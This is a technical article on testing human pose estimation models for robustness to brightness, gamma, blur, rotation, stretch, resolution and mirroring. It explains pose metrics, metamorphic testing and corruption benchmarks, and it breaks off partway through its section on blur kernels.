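# Testing human pose estimators with image transformations: brightness, gamma, blur, rotation, stretch, resolution and mirroring

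## What a pose estimator outputs and what a transformation test checks

Human pose estimation is the task of locating keypoints, which are named points on a person's body such as the left elbow or the right knee, in a photograph or video frame. A human pose estimator is a program, now almost always a neural network, that returns pixel coordinates for each keypoint. Engineers use the coordinates for sports analysis, sign language recognition and controlling drones by gesture. Many also use them to reconstruct a body in three dimensions from a single camera. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Monocular and Multi-view 3D Human Pose Estimation Models* (2026), much of the 3D error comes from the 2D keypoints.

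An estimator that does well on clean photographs can still go wrong on dark, blurred or tilted ones. To find out how badly, a tester applies a transformation, which is a defined change to the image such as a 10° rotation or a mirror flip, and checks whether the estimator puts the keypoints in the right places. The main difficulty is working out where the keypoints should be.

Pose estimators do not share a standard list of keypoints. COCO, the photograph collection most often used to train 2D estimators, has 17: nose, eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. MediaPipe Holistic, a widely used open-source estimator, returns 33 for the body, 21 for each hand and 468 for the face. Test images hand-labelled for one list are therefore of limited use for another, a problem that Duran, Laurent and colleagues raise in *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025).

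### From photograph to coordinates

A top-down estimator first finds a rectangle around each person, then looks for that person's keypoints inside it. *Deep High-Resolution Representation Learning for Human Pose Estimation* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced HRNet, the network whose steps are described below. The numbers come from a made-up example, a photograph 1280 pixels wide and 720 high with one person standing in it.

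1. A separate person detector returns a box around the person. Its top-left corner is at (500, 100), and it is 300 pixels wide and 512 high.
2. The software widens the box until height to width is 4:3, which here gives 384 × 512 with the left edge at x = 458, and crops the photograph to it.
3. It rescales the crop to the input size, the fixed size that the network accepts: 192 wide and 256 high. One input pixel now stands for two source pixels in each direction.
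4. The network outputs one heatmap per keypoint, a grid in which each cell holds a confidence that the keypoint lies there. The grid typically has a quarter of the input's width and height, as *Bias-Compensated Integral Regression for Human Pose Estimation* (2023) notes, so here it is 48 × 64 and each cell covers 8 × 8 source pixels.
5. For the left wrist the highest cell is at column 30, row 40. The software shifts this point a quarter of a cell towards the second-highest cell, which is the neighbour on the right, and undoes the rescaling and the crop: x = 458 + 30.25 × 8 = 700 and y = 100 + 40 × 8 = 420.

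*FlyPose* (Farooq, Brenner and Stütz, 2026) still uses nearly the same design on board a drone, with a newer detector and a transformer as the pose network. It also resizes each person without distorting the body's proportions. Besides networks that output heatmaps, *PoseBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers networks that predict the coordinates directly and others that sort each coordinate into one of many narrow bins.

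If the detector fails on a dark picture, there is no crop and the pose network never runs, even if it works well in the dark. *Unified Category-Level Object Detection and Pose Estimation from RGB Images* (2025), which is about objects and not people, describes a way to tell detector failures from pose network failures. Running the detector on the clean image and degrading only the crop tests the pose network alone, while degrading the whole image tests both stages together.

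Source resolution, the number of pixels in the supplied picture, is also different from input size. The person in the example has twice as many pixels in each direction as the network can use, so halving the photograph's resolution may reduce the pose network's accuracy very little. A person 100 pixels tall in the background has no extra pixels to lose. Small inputs also increase rounding error because each heatmap cell covers more of the body, and the quarter-cell shift corrects this only roughly. *Distribution-Aware Coordinate Representation for Human Pose Estimation* (2019) replaces the shift with an estimate based on the shape of the whole peak, which loses much less accuracy when the input shrinks.

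HRNet runs on both the crop and a mirrored copy of it and averages the two sets of heatmaps. A mirrored photograph should therefore give the network the same two crops in the opposite order, provided that the detector's box is mirrored too. A mirror test on such a model would mostly measure the detector and the coordinate arithmetic. That arithmetic can be slightly off, and *The Devil is in the Details* (2019) derives conversions that make the flipped result line up exactly with the original.

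Bottom-up estimators first find all the elbows, wrists and knees in the full picture, then group them into people. OpenPose, the best-known example, groups them using extra maps that encode the position and direction of each limb. Top-down models are generally more accurate, but the computation they need grows in proportion to the number of people, according to *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs* (2026). One-stage models such as YOLO-Pose predict people and keypoints in a single pass.

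Top-down and bottom-up estimators can fail differently. *Benchmarking and Error Diagnosis in Multi-Instance Pose Estimation* (Ronchi and Perona, 2017) compared the two leading entries of COCO's 2016 contest, one of each type. The bottom-up entry placed keypoints on the wrong person twice as often, and the top-down entry had about 1% more outright misses.

### Measuring the error

COCO scores a predicted pose by object keypoint similarity (OKS), which runs from 0 to 1:

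OKS = Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ² / (2s²kᵢ²)) · δ(vᵢ > 0) / Σᵢ δ(vᵢ > 0)

Here dᵢ is the distance in pixels between the predicted keypoint i and the human label, s is the size of the person (the square root of the person's area in pixels), and kᵢ is a tolerance for that type of keypoint. The δ term is 1 for a keypoint that the annotators labelled and 0 otherwise, so OKS is an average over the labelled keypoints. The tolerances come from 5,000 images that several people annotated, and kᵢ is large for keypoints where the annotators' clicks scatter widely, such as hips.

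The wrist from the example makes this concrete. Suppose the annotator had put it at (688, 404). The prediction (700, 420) is 12 pixels off in x and 16 in y, so d = 20. Let the person's area be 62,500 pixels, which makes s = 250, and suppose that only two other keypoints have labels, a hip and an eye, and that both predictions are also 20 pixels off. The copy of COCO's scoring code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, gives the tolerances:

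| Keypoint | k | Error | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 0.124 | 20 px | 0.81 |
| Hip | 0.214 | 20 px | 0.93 |
| Eye | 0.050 | 20 px | 0.28 |

The average is 0.67. The same 20 pixels are nearly harmless at the hip and a plain miss at the eye.

Average precision (AP) combines these similarities into one number for a whole dataset. The scoring code ranks the predicted people by confidence and matches each to the labelled person with whom it has the highest OKS. A prediction counts as correct if its OKS reaches a threshold. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled people found. The code averages precision over 101 levels of recall for each of ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, then takes the mean of the ten results. The person above meets the thresholds of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 and fails the other six, so a test set containing only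 that person would have an AP of 0.40, which papers usually print as 40.

The percentage of correct keypoints (PCK), which goes back to Yang and Ramanan's *Articulated Human Detection with Flexible Mixtures-of-Parts* (2013), is simpler. A keypoint is correct if it lies within some fraction of a body length from its label. For PCKh, the version used with the MPII dataset of everyday activities, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Evaluation toolkit* sets the tolerance at 50% of the head segment's length. Sun and colleagues specify this length as 60% of the diagonal of the labelled head box. If the head box in the example measures 60 × 80 pixels, its diagonal is 100, the head length is 60 and the tolerance is 30. The wrist and hip both count as correct, as they would if they were off by 1 pixel or by 29.

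PCKh can miss keypoint drift that OKS would register, and it is nearly saturated on MPII. In 2019, the smaller and larger HRNet models both scored 92.3 there, while the larger one scored higher on COCO. AP also depends on how predictions are ranked by confidence. Ronchi and Perona found that ideal confidence scores would have raised AP by about 5% with every keypoint left in place. A transformation that changes only the confidence scores could therefore lower AP.

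### Staying put and moving along

A photometric change, such as darkening or slight blurring, alters pixel values without moving anything in the image, so the keypoints should stay where they were. In the example photograph, the wrist should remain at (700, 420). A geometric change moves the pixels, and the keypoints have to move with them. Stretching the photograph to 1.25 times its width moves the wrist to (875, 420), so an estimator that still output (700, 420) would be off by 175 pixels.

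In a geometric test, the tester has to compute the new keypoint positions, and a mistake in that computation looks like a fault in the model. Lowering the resolution falls between a geometric change and an image-quality change. Duran and colleagues class it as image quality and expect the keypoints to stay the same. That is correct as long as the coordinates are fractions of the image's width and height.

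Some transformations remove body parts from the image. A large enough rotation can move a foot out of the frame. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, uses 23 kinds of image damage. Sixteen leave the human annotations valid, but the other seven crop, warp or cover the scene, so *CrowdCC* had to delete the annotations for heads that were no longer visible. The median loss was 9.4% of heads. A pose test also needs to delete annotations for joints that are no longer visible, or it will penalize a model for not finding them.

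### The oracle problem

All of this requires a known correct answer, which most images lack. Software testers call this the oracle problem: the tester can run the program but has no independent source (an "oracle") for the correct output. In pose estimation, getting correct outputs means having people mark the joints in each image, which is slow and expensive. Pu, Chong and Lim (2023) observe in *Robustness Evaluation in Hand Pose Estimation Models using Metamorphic Testing* that existing hand datasets mostly contain clean images without blur or unusual lighting. These datasets therefore provide few correct answers for the conditions a tester worries about.

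One way around the problem is to reuse existing labels. The tester degrades the images in an annotated dataset and scores the model against the original annotations, which still apply because blurring an image doesn't move the person's joints. Such a corruption benchmark measures how far the model's predictions are from the positions people marked, which only approximate the true ones. Ronchi and Perona put disagreement among annotators at around 30% for similarities above 0.85. The method works only on labelled images, which may look nothing like the footage the model is meant for.

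The alternative is a metamorphic test, which runs the model on an image and on a transformed copy, then checks a relation between the two outputs. Duran and colleagues give the example of a program whose output should double when its input doubles, which can be checked without knowing either correct value. For pose, the relation gives the position that each keypoint from the original image should have in the transformed one. If the error against that position reaches a threshold the tester has chosen, the pair is a violation. The model must then be wrong on at least one of the two images, but the test doesn't show which.

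This works on any footage. Duran and colleagues ran it on 55,775 frames of signed German weather forecasts that have no keypoint labels. They also ran the model twice on each unaltered image to check that its output was the same both times, so that any difference would come from the transformation. But a self-comparison cannot detect mistakes that the model makes consistently. The model passes if it confuses the left and right wrist in both pictures, or if it misses the person in both, whereas missing the person in only one counts as the worst possible violation.

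### How these tests developed

The approach started with image classifiers, programs that only name what a picture contains. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, published ImageNet-C, a set of photographs degraded with 75 generated corruptions (as counted in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), and ImageNet-P, which measures how stable a classifier's answer is as a picture gradually changes. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *When Human Pose Estimation Meets Robustness*, tested pose estimators by applying 15 types of corruption at five strengths to COCO and two other datasets. Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 60 models, including transformers that had appeared since, on ten types of corruption, and added animals. Pu and colleagues (2023) applied metamorphic testing to hand pose, using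 occlusion, exposure and motion blur, but scored each result against the datasets' labels. Duran and colleagues (2025) tested without labels and reported violations for body keypoints and, separately, for hand keypoints. *SDPose* (2025) scores models on COCO images with one of 13 corruptions each, and on copies repainted in the style of Monet or of Japanese woodblock prints. The corruptions used in *SDPose* and by Ma and colleagues don't include rotation, stretching or mirroring, so most of the evidence on geometric changes has to come from metamorphic tests.

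## Choosing the transformations and their strengths

A test run needs a suite, a fixed set of transformations and strengths that the tester applies to the same images every time. The choice of suite affects the result. Without rotation in the suite, the tester can't find out that a model fails on tilted pictures, and if the suite pairs heavy blur with mild darkening, blur will look like the bigger problem.

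### What the published suites contain

Wang and colleagues used the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at its five severity levels. This gives 75 degraded copies of each dataset, or 375,000 images for COCO's 5,000 validation images. Ma and colleagues chose ten corruptions, also at five severity levels, to imitate damage during capture, transmission and storage. Pu and colleagues tested only problems known to affect hand footage. Duran and colleagues wanted their tool, MET-POSE, to work for any application, so their suite is the broadest.

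| | Wang and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Pu and colleagues (hands) | Duran and colleagues | *SDPose* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5 levels | 5 levels, brighter only | – | 9 settings | 1 level |
| Gamma | – | 5 levels, darker only | 4 settings, darker and brighter | 8 settings | – |
| Blur | defocus, glass, motion, zoom; 5 levels each | motion; 5 levels | motion; 3 directions, 1 length | motion; 15 settings | defocus, glass, motion, zoom; 1 level each |
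| Rotation | – | – | – | 0.5° to 25° | – |
| Stretch | – | – | – | 12 settings, factors 0.6 to 1.4 | – |
| Resolution | pixelation; 5 levels | pixelation; 5 levels | – | 11 settings, 10% to 98% | pixelation; 1 level |
| Mirroring | – | – | – | left–right, upside down, both | – |
| Other | noise, snow, frost, fog, contrast, elastic distortion, JPEG | noise, JPEG, fewer colours, contrast, black masks | black circles over joints | greyscale, recolouring, bilateral filter | noise, snow, fog, contrast, JPEG |

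The two corruption benchmarks contain no rotation, stretching or mirroring, which would move the keypoints away from the human labels. The closest they come to a geometric change is the elastic distortion in Wang and colleagues' list, which shifts small patches of the image. MET-POSE includes many geometric changes but no noise or JPEG compression, so none of these suites covers both kinds of change.

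MET-POSE reports 122 rules in its results, but the settings it lists add up to 121. The missing one is probably a rotation of 0.5°, which appears in the results but not in the list. Of these settings, 28 are bilateral filters, which smooth away texture but keep edges, and only four or five are rotations. The imbalance matters because Duran and colleagues count an image as a failure if it violates any single rule, so each extra setting gives the model another chance to fail.

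Both corruption benchmarks use the name "COCO-C" for their degraded COCO images, but they apply different sets of corruptions. They share seven: Gaussian noise, impulse noise, motion blur, pixelation, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast. Wang and colleagues add eight more, and Ma and colleagues add three. The smaller HRNet model averages 53.0 AP on Wang and colleagues' version and 56.3 on Ma and colleagues', but its averages on the seven shared corruptions are almost the same, at 55.4 and 55.2. Most of the gap comes from zoom blur, the smear caused by a camera moving quickly towards its subject, which only Wang and colleagues include. The model scores only 19.2 on it. A published COCO-C score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

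*SDPose* added a third degraded version of COCO in 2025. It uses Wang and colleagues' corruptions except frost and elastic distortion, always at severity 3. Each image gets one corruption, drawn at random, so a test takes one pass over the 5,000 images instead of 75. But each corruption gets only about 385 images, and the result can't show how quickly a model gets worse as severity increases.

Two tests from 2026 are tied more closely to particular uses. Cao (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Body Estimation in Pixels, World Space and Scenes*, describes a system that recovers a 3D body from ordinary video. Its test covers motion blur, low resolution, low light, occlusion and acrobatics. *RSC-GestureNet* (2026) is about recognising the hand signals of Chinese traffic police. Its image test degrades frames with low light and motion blur, both likely at a road junction, and reruns MediaPipe on them.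 A larger test in the same paper damages the extracted pose data directly, for example by dropping keypoints or adding jitter. It measures how well the gesture recogniser copes with bad keypoints, not which images produce them.

### Selecting for a use

A tester can start by listing what could affect the picture before it reaches the model. Suppose the pose estimator will be used to recognise sign language on video calls. The camera may sit in a dim room, tilt with the laptop lid or send a mirrored image. When the connection is weak, the codec (the software that compresses the video) lowers the resolution and adds blocky artefacts. The signer moves their hands fast and may sign with either hand. The tester can leave out snow, zoom blur and upside-down pictures, because they won't occur on such a call.

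Duran and colleagues show what happens without this step. Their full set includes upside-down images and people with skin painted solid blue. They note that some settings don't suit their data, sign language and film stills, and that these produce artificially high error rates. So they also ran a restricted set of 19 rules:

- the unchanged image and a greyscale copy
- one brightness setting and one gamma setting
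- the longest motion blur, in two directions
- resolution reduced to 70% and to 20%
- rotation by 0.5° and by 10°
- three stretches and a left–right mirror
- three bilateral filters, and a colour shift of the hair or the background

With an allowed median error of up to 20% of the distance between the shoulders, the full set flagged every sign language frame, and the restricted set flagged 37%.

Even the restricted set includes doubtful transformations. One stretch reduces the picture to 60% of its width, whereas squeezing a 16:9 video into a 4:3 frame reduces it only to 75%.

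A transformation that never occurs in practice can still be a useful test. A colour video call doesn't arrive in greyscale, but a model whose keypoints jump when the colour disappears is relying on something unrelated to pose, and may also fail on an unusual shirt. Duran and colleagues kept greyscale for this reason. It makes sense to report these diagnostic transformations separately from those that imitate real footage, because a violation means something different in each case.

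The suite also needs the unchanged image as a control. In a labelled benchmark, it supplies the clean score. In a metamorphic test, running the model on it again checks for randomness in the model. MediaPipe passed this check in the single-image mode that Duran and colleagues used. Had it failed, they would have needed to repeat every experiment several times. It is worth passing the control through the same software as the other images, including a rotation by 0° and the final save, because saving a JPEG slightly damages the picture. The 0.5° rotation is a second control. Hardly anyone can see a tilt that small, so a large jump in the keypoints suggests an unstable model or a bug in the test.

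### Setting the strengths

Strengths are easiest to justify in units that a person could measure on the real footage, such as degrees of tilt for rotation and photographic stops for darkness. Each stop halves the light, but image files store brightness on a curve, so one stop less light multiplies the pixel values by about 0.73, not by 0.5. A parameter value alone can be misleading. For example, a gamma of 0.2 is the darkest setting in Ma and colleagues' suite and the brightest in Pu and colleagues', because the two groups define gamma in opposite ways.

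The effect of blur depends on its length relative to the size of the body. The longest blur in MET-POSE is 11 pixels, about 2% of the height of the 512-pixel person in the example photograph, but 11% of the height of a 100-pixel person in the background. It would have little effect on the larger person. Pu and colleagues used a 20-pixel blur, or 8% of the image width, on 244-pixel-wide images filled by a single hand. Cao sets blur at 1.5% to 3.5% of the image's longer side, which adjusts for the size of the image but not for a person who takes up only a small part of it.

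The right blur length depends on the subject's speed and the shutter time. A signing hand moving at 3 metres per second travels 2.5 cm during an exposure of 1/120 of a second, 5 cm in 1/60 and 10 cm in 1/30, which a webcam might use in a dim room. For shoulders 40 cm apart, these distances are 6%, 12% and 25% of shoulder width. In real footage only the hand and forearm smear, so blurring the whole frame makes the test harder by also smearing the face and shoulders.

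Resolution has a similar problem, since shrinking images by a fixed factor such as one half makes pose estimates worse only for people who have no more pixels than the estimator needs. Cao instead shrinks images to a set size of 240 to 360 pixels and then enlarges them again.

For the video call, a suite might look like this. The strengths are illustrative, and a tester with real recordings should measure them.

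| What happens on the call | Transformation | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Dim room | Lower exposure | 1, 2 and 3 stops |
| Fast hands | Motion blur | 6%, 12% and 25% of shoulder width |
| Tilted laptop or phone | Rotation | 3°, 6° and 12°, both ways |
| Weak connection | Lower resolution | 360, 240 and 180 pixels high |
| Weak connection | Compression with the call's own codec | Its three lowest bitrates |
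| Wrong aspect ratio | Stretch | Width × 0.75 and × 1.33 |
| Mirrored self-view | Mirroring | Left–right |
| Nothing | Control | Unchanged image |

This gives 21 altered copies of each frame. MET-POSE uses 122, so running it over all the sign language frames takes about 6.8 million passes through the model.

Most rows have three levels because an image can pass a strong setting and still fail a weaker one. Duran and colleagues compared blur lengths on FLIC, a dataset of film stills. Of the images that failed with a 5-pixel blur, 8% passed with an 11-pixel blur in the same direction, so testing only the longer blur would have missed those failures. They attributed this to the complexity of MediaPipe.

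The upper limit for each strength is less obvious. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues base the limit on human vision, so that a model should cope with any change that doesn't alter what a person perceives. They search through a parameter's values and use an image-quality formula to estimate when people would start to notice the change. On one street photograph, the formula rated Gaussian noise as invisible up to a variance of 0.067, but the object detector YOLO v4 mistook a sign for a traffic light at 0.001.

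The idea is sound, but the formula needs checking by eye. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 is a standard deviation of 0.26, about a quarter of the range, which anybody would see. "Invisible" is also a stricter limit than a pose test needs, since people can find an elbow in a plainly blurred picture. A more direct method is to ask a few people to click on the wrists and elbows in the transformed images. If their clicks scatter more widely than the error the test allows, the image no longer has a clear right answer and the strength is too high.

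In the corruption benchmarks, severity levels are only labels for rows of parameters, so severity 3 of one corruption need not be as strong as severity 3 of another. In Ma and colleagues' suite, severity 3 means adding 0.3 to the brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a JPEG quality of 15%, or a motion blur with a radius of 15 pixels. The steps between levels are uneven too. For example, impulse noise replaces 3%, 6%, 9%, 17% and 27% of the pixels at severities 1 to 5. The same level can also mean different strengths on different datasets. For black masks, severity 1 on a dataset of heavily overlapping people uses the same 20-pixel mask as severity 4 on COCO.

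These choices affect the rankings. Averaged over the five levels, the smaller HRNet model loses about 4 points of AP to brightness changes and 32 to motion blur. Part of that difference surely comes from how models work, but part comes from how much blur the benchmark's designers assigned to each level. Hendrycks and Dietterich reduced this problem for image classifiers by dividing each corruption's error by the error of an older network, AlexNet, on the same corruption. The pose benchmarks take plain averages, so the corruptions with the harshest settings lower the overall score the most.

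The strengths of different transformations, such as a 10° tilt and 5% blur, can't be compared directly. A tester can instead find the strength at which each transformation pushes the error past the limit, and then check how often the real footage exceeds that strength. If a model holds up to a 10° tilt and to 5% blur, but 1% of the recordings tilt further and 20% are blurrier, blur is the more urgent problem for that use.

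## Brightness, contrast and gamma

Changing brightness, contrast or gamma alters pixel values but doesn't move anything in the image, so the expected keypoints are the same as in the original. The formulas are simple, but test suites define "brightness" and "gamma" differently, and some settings do the opposite of what their names suggest.

Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white) in each of three colour channels. Suppose the person in the example photograph wears a grey sleeve with the value 64 in each channel, in front of a grey wall with the value 80. The sleeve and wall differ by 16 levels, which the estimator can use to find the forearm.

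### The formulas

For brightness, Duran and colleagues replace each channel value v with

v′ = a + m·v

The tutorial of the image-processing library OpenCV uses the same formula and calls m the "gain" (loosely, contrast) and a the "bias" (brightness). The "brightness" setting of a = 20 and m = 0.8 also mildly reduces contrast. It raises the sleeve from 64 to 71 and the wall from 80 to 84, but leaves a pixel at 100 unchanged and lowers a pixel at 200 to 180.

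ImageNet-C uses another method to brighten images. YAMLE, a Python package for machine learning, includes an adapted copy of Hendrycks and Dietterich's original code. The code converts the image to HSV, which describes a colour by hue, saturation and value (V, the largest of the three channels on a scale from 0 to 1). It adds a constant to V, caps the result at 1 and converts back. This in effect multiplies all three channels of a pixel by the same factor, so the colour keeps its hue. At the strongest setting, which adds 0.5, a skin tone of (200, 140, 110) becomes about (255, 179, 140), which is still recognisably skin. Adding the same amount, 127.5, to each channel separately gives (255, 255, 238), which is nearly white.

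For contrast, the ImageNet-C code computes

v′ = μ + c·(v − μ)

where μ is the mean of the channel over the whole image and c is below 1. This is the linear formula again, with m = c and a = (1 − c)·μ. The MET-POSE setting a = 20, m = 0.4, listed under brightness, therefore does exactly what ImageNet-C's mildest contrast setting would do to a picture with a mean of 33. Because μ comes from the whole image, degrading the full photograph and degrading only the person's crop give different pixels.

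Gamma is a power law:

v′ = 255·(v/255)^γ

Gamma leaves black and white unchanged and changes the values between them. The sleeve's pixel value of 64 becomes 128 at γ = 0.5, 16 at γ = 2 and 0 at γ = 5.

Pu and colleagues use γ = 5 to stand for strong underexposure, but a dim room also dims white objects, and gamma leaves white at 255. Multiplication is closer to what a shorter exposure does. Three stops less light, for example, means a = 0 and m = 0.39. (Real low light also brings sensor noise, which none of these formulas adds.)

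The table applies the formulas to the sleeve and the wall, rounding to whole levels and assuming an image mean of 120 for contrast.

| Transformation | Sleeve | Wall | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 80 | 16 |
| a = 20, m = 0.8 | 71 | 84 | 13 |
| a = 20, m = 1.6 | 122 | 148 | 26 |
| ImageNet-C brightness, severity 5 | 192 | 208 | 16 |
| ImageNet-C contrast, severity 1 | 98 | 104 | 6 |
| ImageNet-C contrast, severity 5 | 117 | 118 | 1 |
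| Three stops less light | 25 | 31 | 6 |
| γ = 0.2 | 193 | 202 | 9 |
| γ = 0.5 | 128 | 143 | 15 |
| γ = 2 | 16 | 25 | 9 |
| γ = 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### The published settings

| Suite | Transformation | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| MET-POSE | Brightness, a + m·v | a = −20 with m = 0.8 or 1.6; a = 0 with m = 1.05 or 1.15; a = 20 with m = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 or 1.6; a = 30 with m = 1.15 |
| MET-POSE | Gamma | Below 1: 0.95, 0.85, 0.5 and 0.25; above 1: 1.05, 1.15, 1.5 and 1.75 |
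| Pu and colleagues | Gamma | 5, 2, 0.5, 0.2 |
| ImageNet-C | Brightness, added to V | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
| ImageNet-C | Contrast, c | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |
| Ma and colleagues | Darkness | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 |

Five of MET-POSE's nine brightness pairs (a, m) brighten the whole picture, only (−20, 0.8) darkens all of it, and the other three mainly change the contrast. Of the brightness pairs and gamma values, the restricted set keeps only (20, 0.8) and γ = 0.5. If the tool's code follows the OpenCV formula, which Duran and colleagues cite, γ = 0.5 brightens the picture, so the restricted set has nothing that imitates a dim room. This is an odd gap in a suite meant for sign language and film stills.

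The four MET-POSE gammas between 0.85 and 1.15 barely change the image, shifting the sleeve's pixel value from 64 to between 52 and 79. Like the 0.5° rotation, they are useful for catching an unstable model, though less so for imitating bad lighting.

Pu and colleagues point out that the hands in their test images keep clear shapes at all four settings. This fits the arithmetic, at least for well-lit hands. At γ = 5, skin with a pixel value of 200 falls to 76, which is still easy to see against a black background. A dark sleeve would not stand out as well. Both darkening and brightening are worth testing, since the most harmful settings differed between models. The hand model NSRM did worst on darkened images, while a combination of BodyHands and OpenPose lost many hands when images were brightened at γ = 0.2.

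Ma and colleagues take their brightness and contrast values from the same scale as ImageNet-C. Their darkness setting is harder to reproduce because it is labelled "gamma" in the parameter list but described as scaling pixel values down by a constant factor. At the strongest level, 0.2, multiplication turns the sleeve and wall into 13 and 16, whereas a power law with exponent 1/0.2 = 5 turns them into 0 and 1. Contrast is similarly ambiguous, with the standard deviation given in the list and the variance in the description. Multiplying the variance by 0.4 reduces the standard deviation only to 0.63 of its original value. Anyone repeating the benchmark should take the settings from the released code and check a few pixels by hand.

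The YAMLE copy of the ImageNet-C code takes the image size as a parameter and uses milder values for images of 32 pixels or less, with contrast factors from 0.75 to 0.15 and brightness shifts from 0.05 to 0.3. A tester who leaves a small size in the call gets an easier test under the same severity numbers.

### What clipping and rounding destroy

All of these changes are reversible until the values are rounded or cut off to fit an 8-bit image file, which loses information because the file can hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255.

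Clipping causes the most obvious damage. At a = 20 and m = 1.6, the top 109 of the 256 levels, from 147 upwards, become pure white. A face at 200 in front of a wall at 160 becomes the same white as the wall, and no later correction can separate them. The difference between the sleeve and the darker wall from the example instead grows from 16 to 26.

In NumPy, the Python library usually used to store the image, 8-bit values wrap around at 256, so adding 20 to 250 without clipping gives 14. This turns highlights black, and the resulting errors can be mistaken for the estimator failing on a slightly brighter picture.

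Rounding does less damage, but it can still remove an edge. The setting a = 20, m = 0.8 maps 256 levels to 205, and reversing it recovers each pixel to within one level. ImageNet-C's strongest contrast setting leaves only 13 or 14 levels for the whole picture. Reversing that setting gives an image whose levels are 20 apart, so a soft fold in a sleeve may disappear.

Gamma can't push values out of range, which the OpenCV tutorial presents as an advantage, but rounding still merges them. At γ = 5, the darkest 74 levels (0 to 73) all become 0. If the code truncates instead of rounding, the darkest 85 become 0, so the wall at 80 goes black along with the sleeve and the edge between them disappears. The tutorial's Java code rounds, while its Python code truncates.

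Strong brightening has the reverse problem in the shadows. At γ = 0.2, a value of 0 stays at 0 but a value of 1 jumps to 84, so invisible speckle in a black background becomes obvious grain. The HSV method can exaggerate colour in a similar way, turning a nearly black pixel of (2, 1, 0) into a vivid orange-brown of about (130, 65, 0) when V rises by 0.5. If a model fails on such an image, the cause may be the grain rather than the brightness.

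A tester who combines several changes, such as a darker exposure followed by lower contrast, should keep pixel values as decimals and round them only once, at the end.

### Gamma in different libraries

Some software raises pixel values to the power γ and some to the power 1/γ. OpenCV's tutorial and PyTorch's `torchvision.transforms.functional.adjust_gamma` use γ, so a setting of 0.5 brightens the image. PyImageSearch's *OpenCV Gamma Correction* (2015) uses 1/γ, so 0.5 darkens it, even though the tutorial's code runs on OpenCV. ImageMagick, a command-line image editor, also darkens below 1, according to Salivity's *How to Apply Gamma Correction in ImageMagick*, a third-party guide.

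At a gamma setting of 0.5, the sleeve pixel's value of 64 becomes 128 in PyTorch but 16 in a tool that uses the reciprocal exponent. A team that develops its suite in one tool and reruns it in the other can swap its dark and bright results without any error message. Running a flat grey image of value 64 through the function at this setting shows which exponent it uses. A report should also state the exponent or give an example, such as "64 becomes 16".

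### Why brightening can be harmless and darkening isn't

In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, the smaller HRNet model loses about 4 points of AP to brightening, 22 to darkness and 20 to low contrast. Engineers often attribute the small loss from brightening to input normalisation, in which the software subtracts a mean from each channel and divides by a standard deviation before the picture enters the network. If the software computed both from the picture itself, it would cancel any linear change exactly. Changing each pixel value v to a + mv changes the mean from μ to a + mμ and the standard deviation from σ to mσ, so every pixel would still come out at (v − μ)/σ.

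Most pose software instead normalises images with fixed constants, typically a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229 for the red channel. Adding 0.1 to a red value then shifts the network's input by 0.44, so this normalisation can't be the explanation by itself.

A better candidate explanation is the way networks respond to edges. Many filters in the first layers compare neighbouring pixels. If a filter's positive and negative weights balance, adding a constant to every pixel doesn't change its output. ImageNet-C brightening keeps the sleeve's step of 16 levels at all five severities, whereas the contrast setting divides it by up to 20. The filter's response shrinks by the same factor and may become too weak for later layers to use. The arithmetic is certain, but the explanation is only plausible, because real networks also have filters that respond to colour or overall lightness,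 and the benchmark scores don't show which filters matter.

Ma and colleagues suspect that overexposure leaves most of the context in a picture intact, and that models do badly on animals in low contrast because fur often matches the surroundings. They tested neither idea. Their animal results are consistent with the second, since one of the simpler models they tried keeps 76% of its clean score on people under the three lighting corruptions, but 64% on animals. However, the two datasets differ in many ways besides fur.

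Developers often vary the brightness and colours of training images at random so that a network learns to ignore such changes. Ma and colleagues retrained a mid-sized transformer, ViTPose-B, with random changes to brightness, contrast, gamma and colour, plus artificial shadows and sun flare. Its average AP over the brightness, darkness and contrast tests rose from 61.9 to 64.2, while its AP on clean images stayed at 75.8. Retraining with blur and noise instead raised the lighting average only to 62.2, so most of the gain came from the lighting changes. Even though the training changes closely resemble the test corruptions, the retrained model still scored more than 11 points lower on the corrupted images than on clean ones.

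The remaining errors could have two causes. The edge may no longer be in the file, or it may be there but fainter than any the model learned to use. A tester can tell these apart by reversing the transformation on the saved 8-bit image and running the model again. At ImageNet-C's mildest contrast setting, the reversal brings the sleeve and wall back to pixel values of 65 and 80, which almost restores the original step between them. If the model then finds the keypoints, the information was still in the file, and a simple correction before the image reaches the network may fix the problem. Otherwise, the camera or the lighting has to change.

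## Blur and lower resolution

Blur and lower resolution, like changes in brightness, usually leave the expected keypoints in place. They reduce accuracy by removing fine detail, which matters most for people who are small in the picture.

### Blur kernels

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The grid of weights is the kernel, and applying it at every position in the picture is a convolution. For motion blur, the weights lie along a line k pixels long at an angle θ:

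v′(x, y) = (1/k) · Σ v(x + t·cos θ, y + t·sin θ), with t running from −(k − 1)/2 to (k − 1)/2

Motion blur imitates a subject or camera that moves k pixels in direction θ at a steady speed while the shutter is open. With k = 5 and θ = 0, the pixel in column 100 becomes the average of the pixels in columns 98 to 102 of the same row.

Dividing by k keeps the brightness constant. Pu and colleagues describe a kernel of 1s and 0s, and their formula has no division. Applied as written, it would turn every pixel with a value above 12 white, so their code presumably includes a division.

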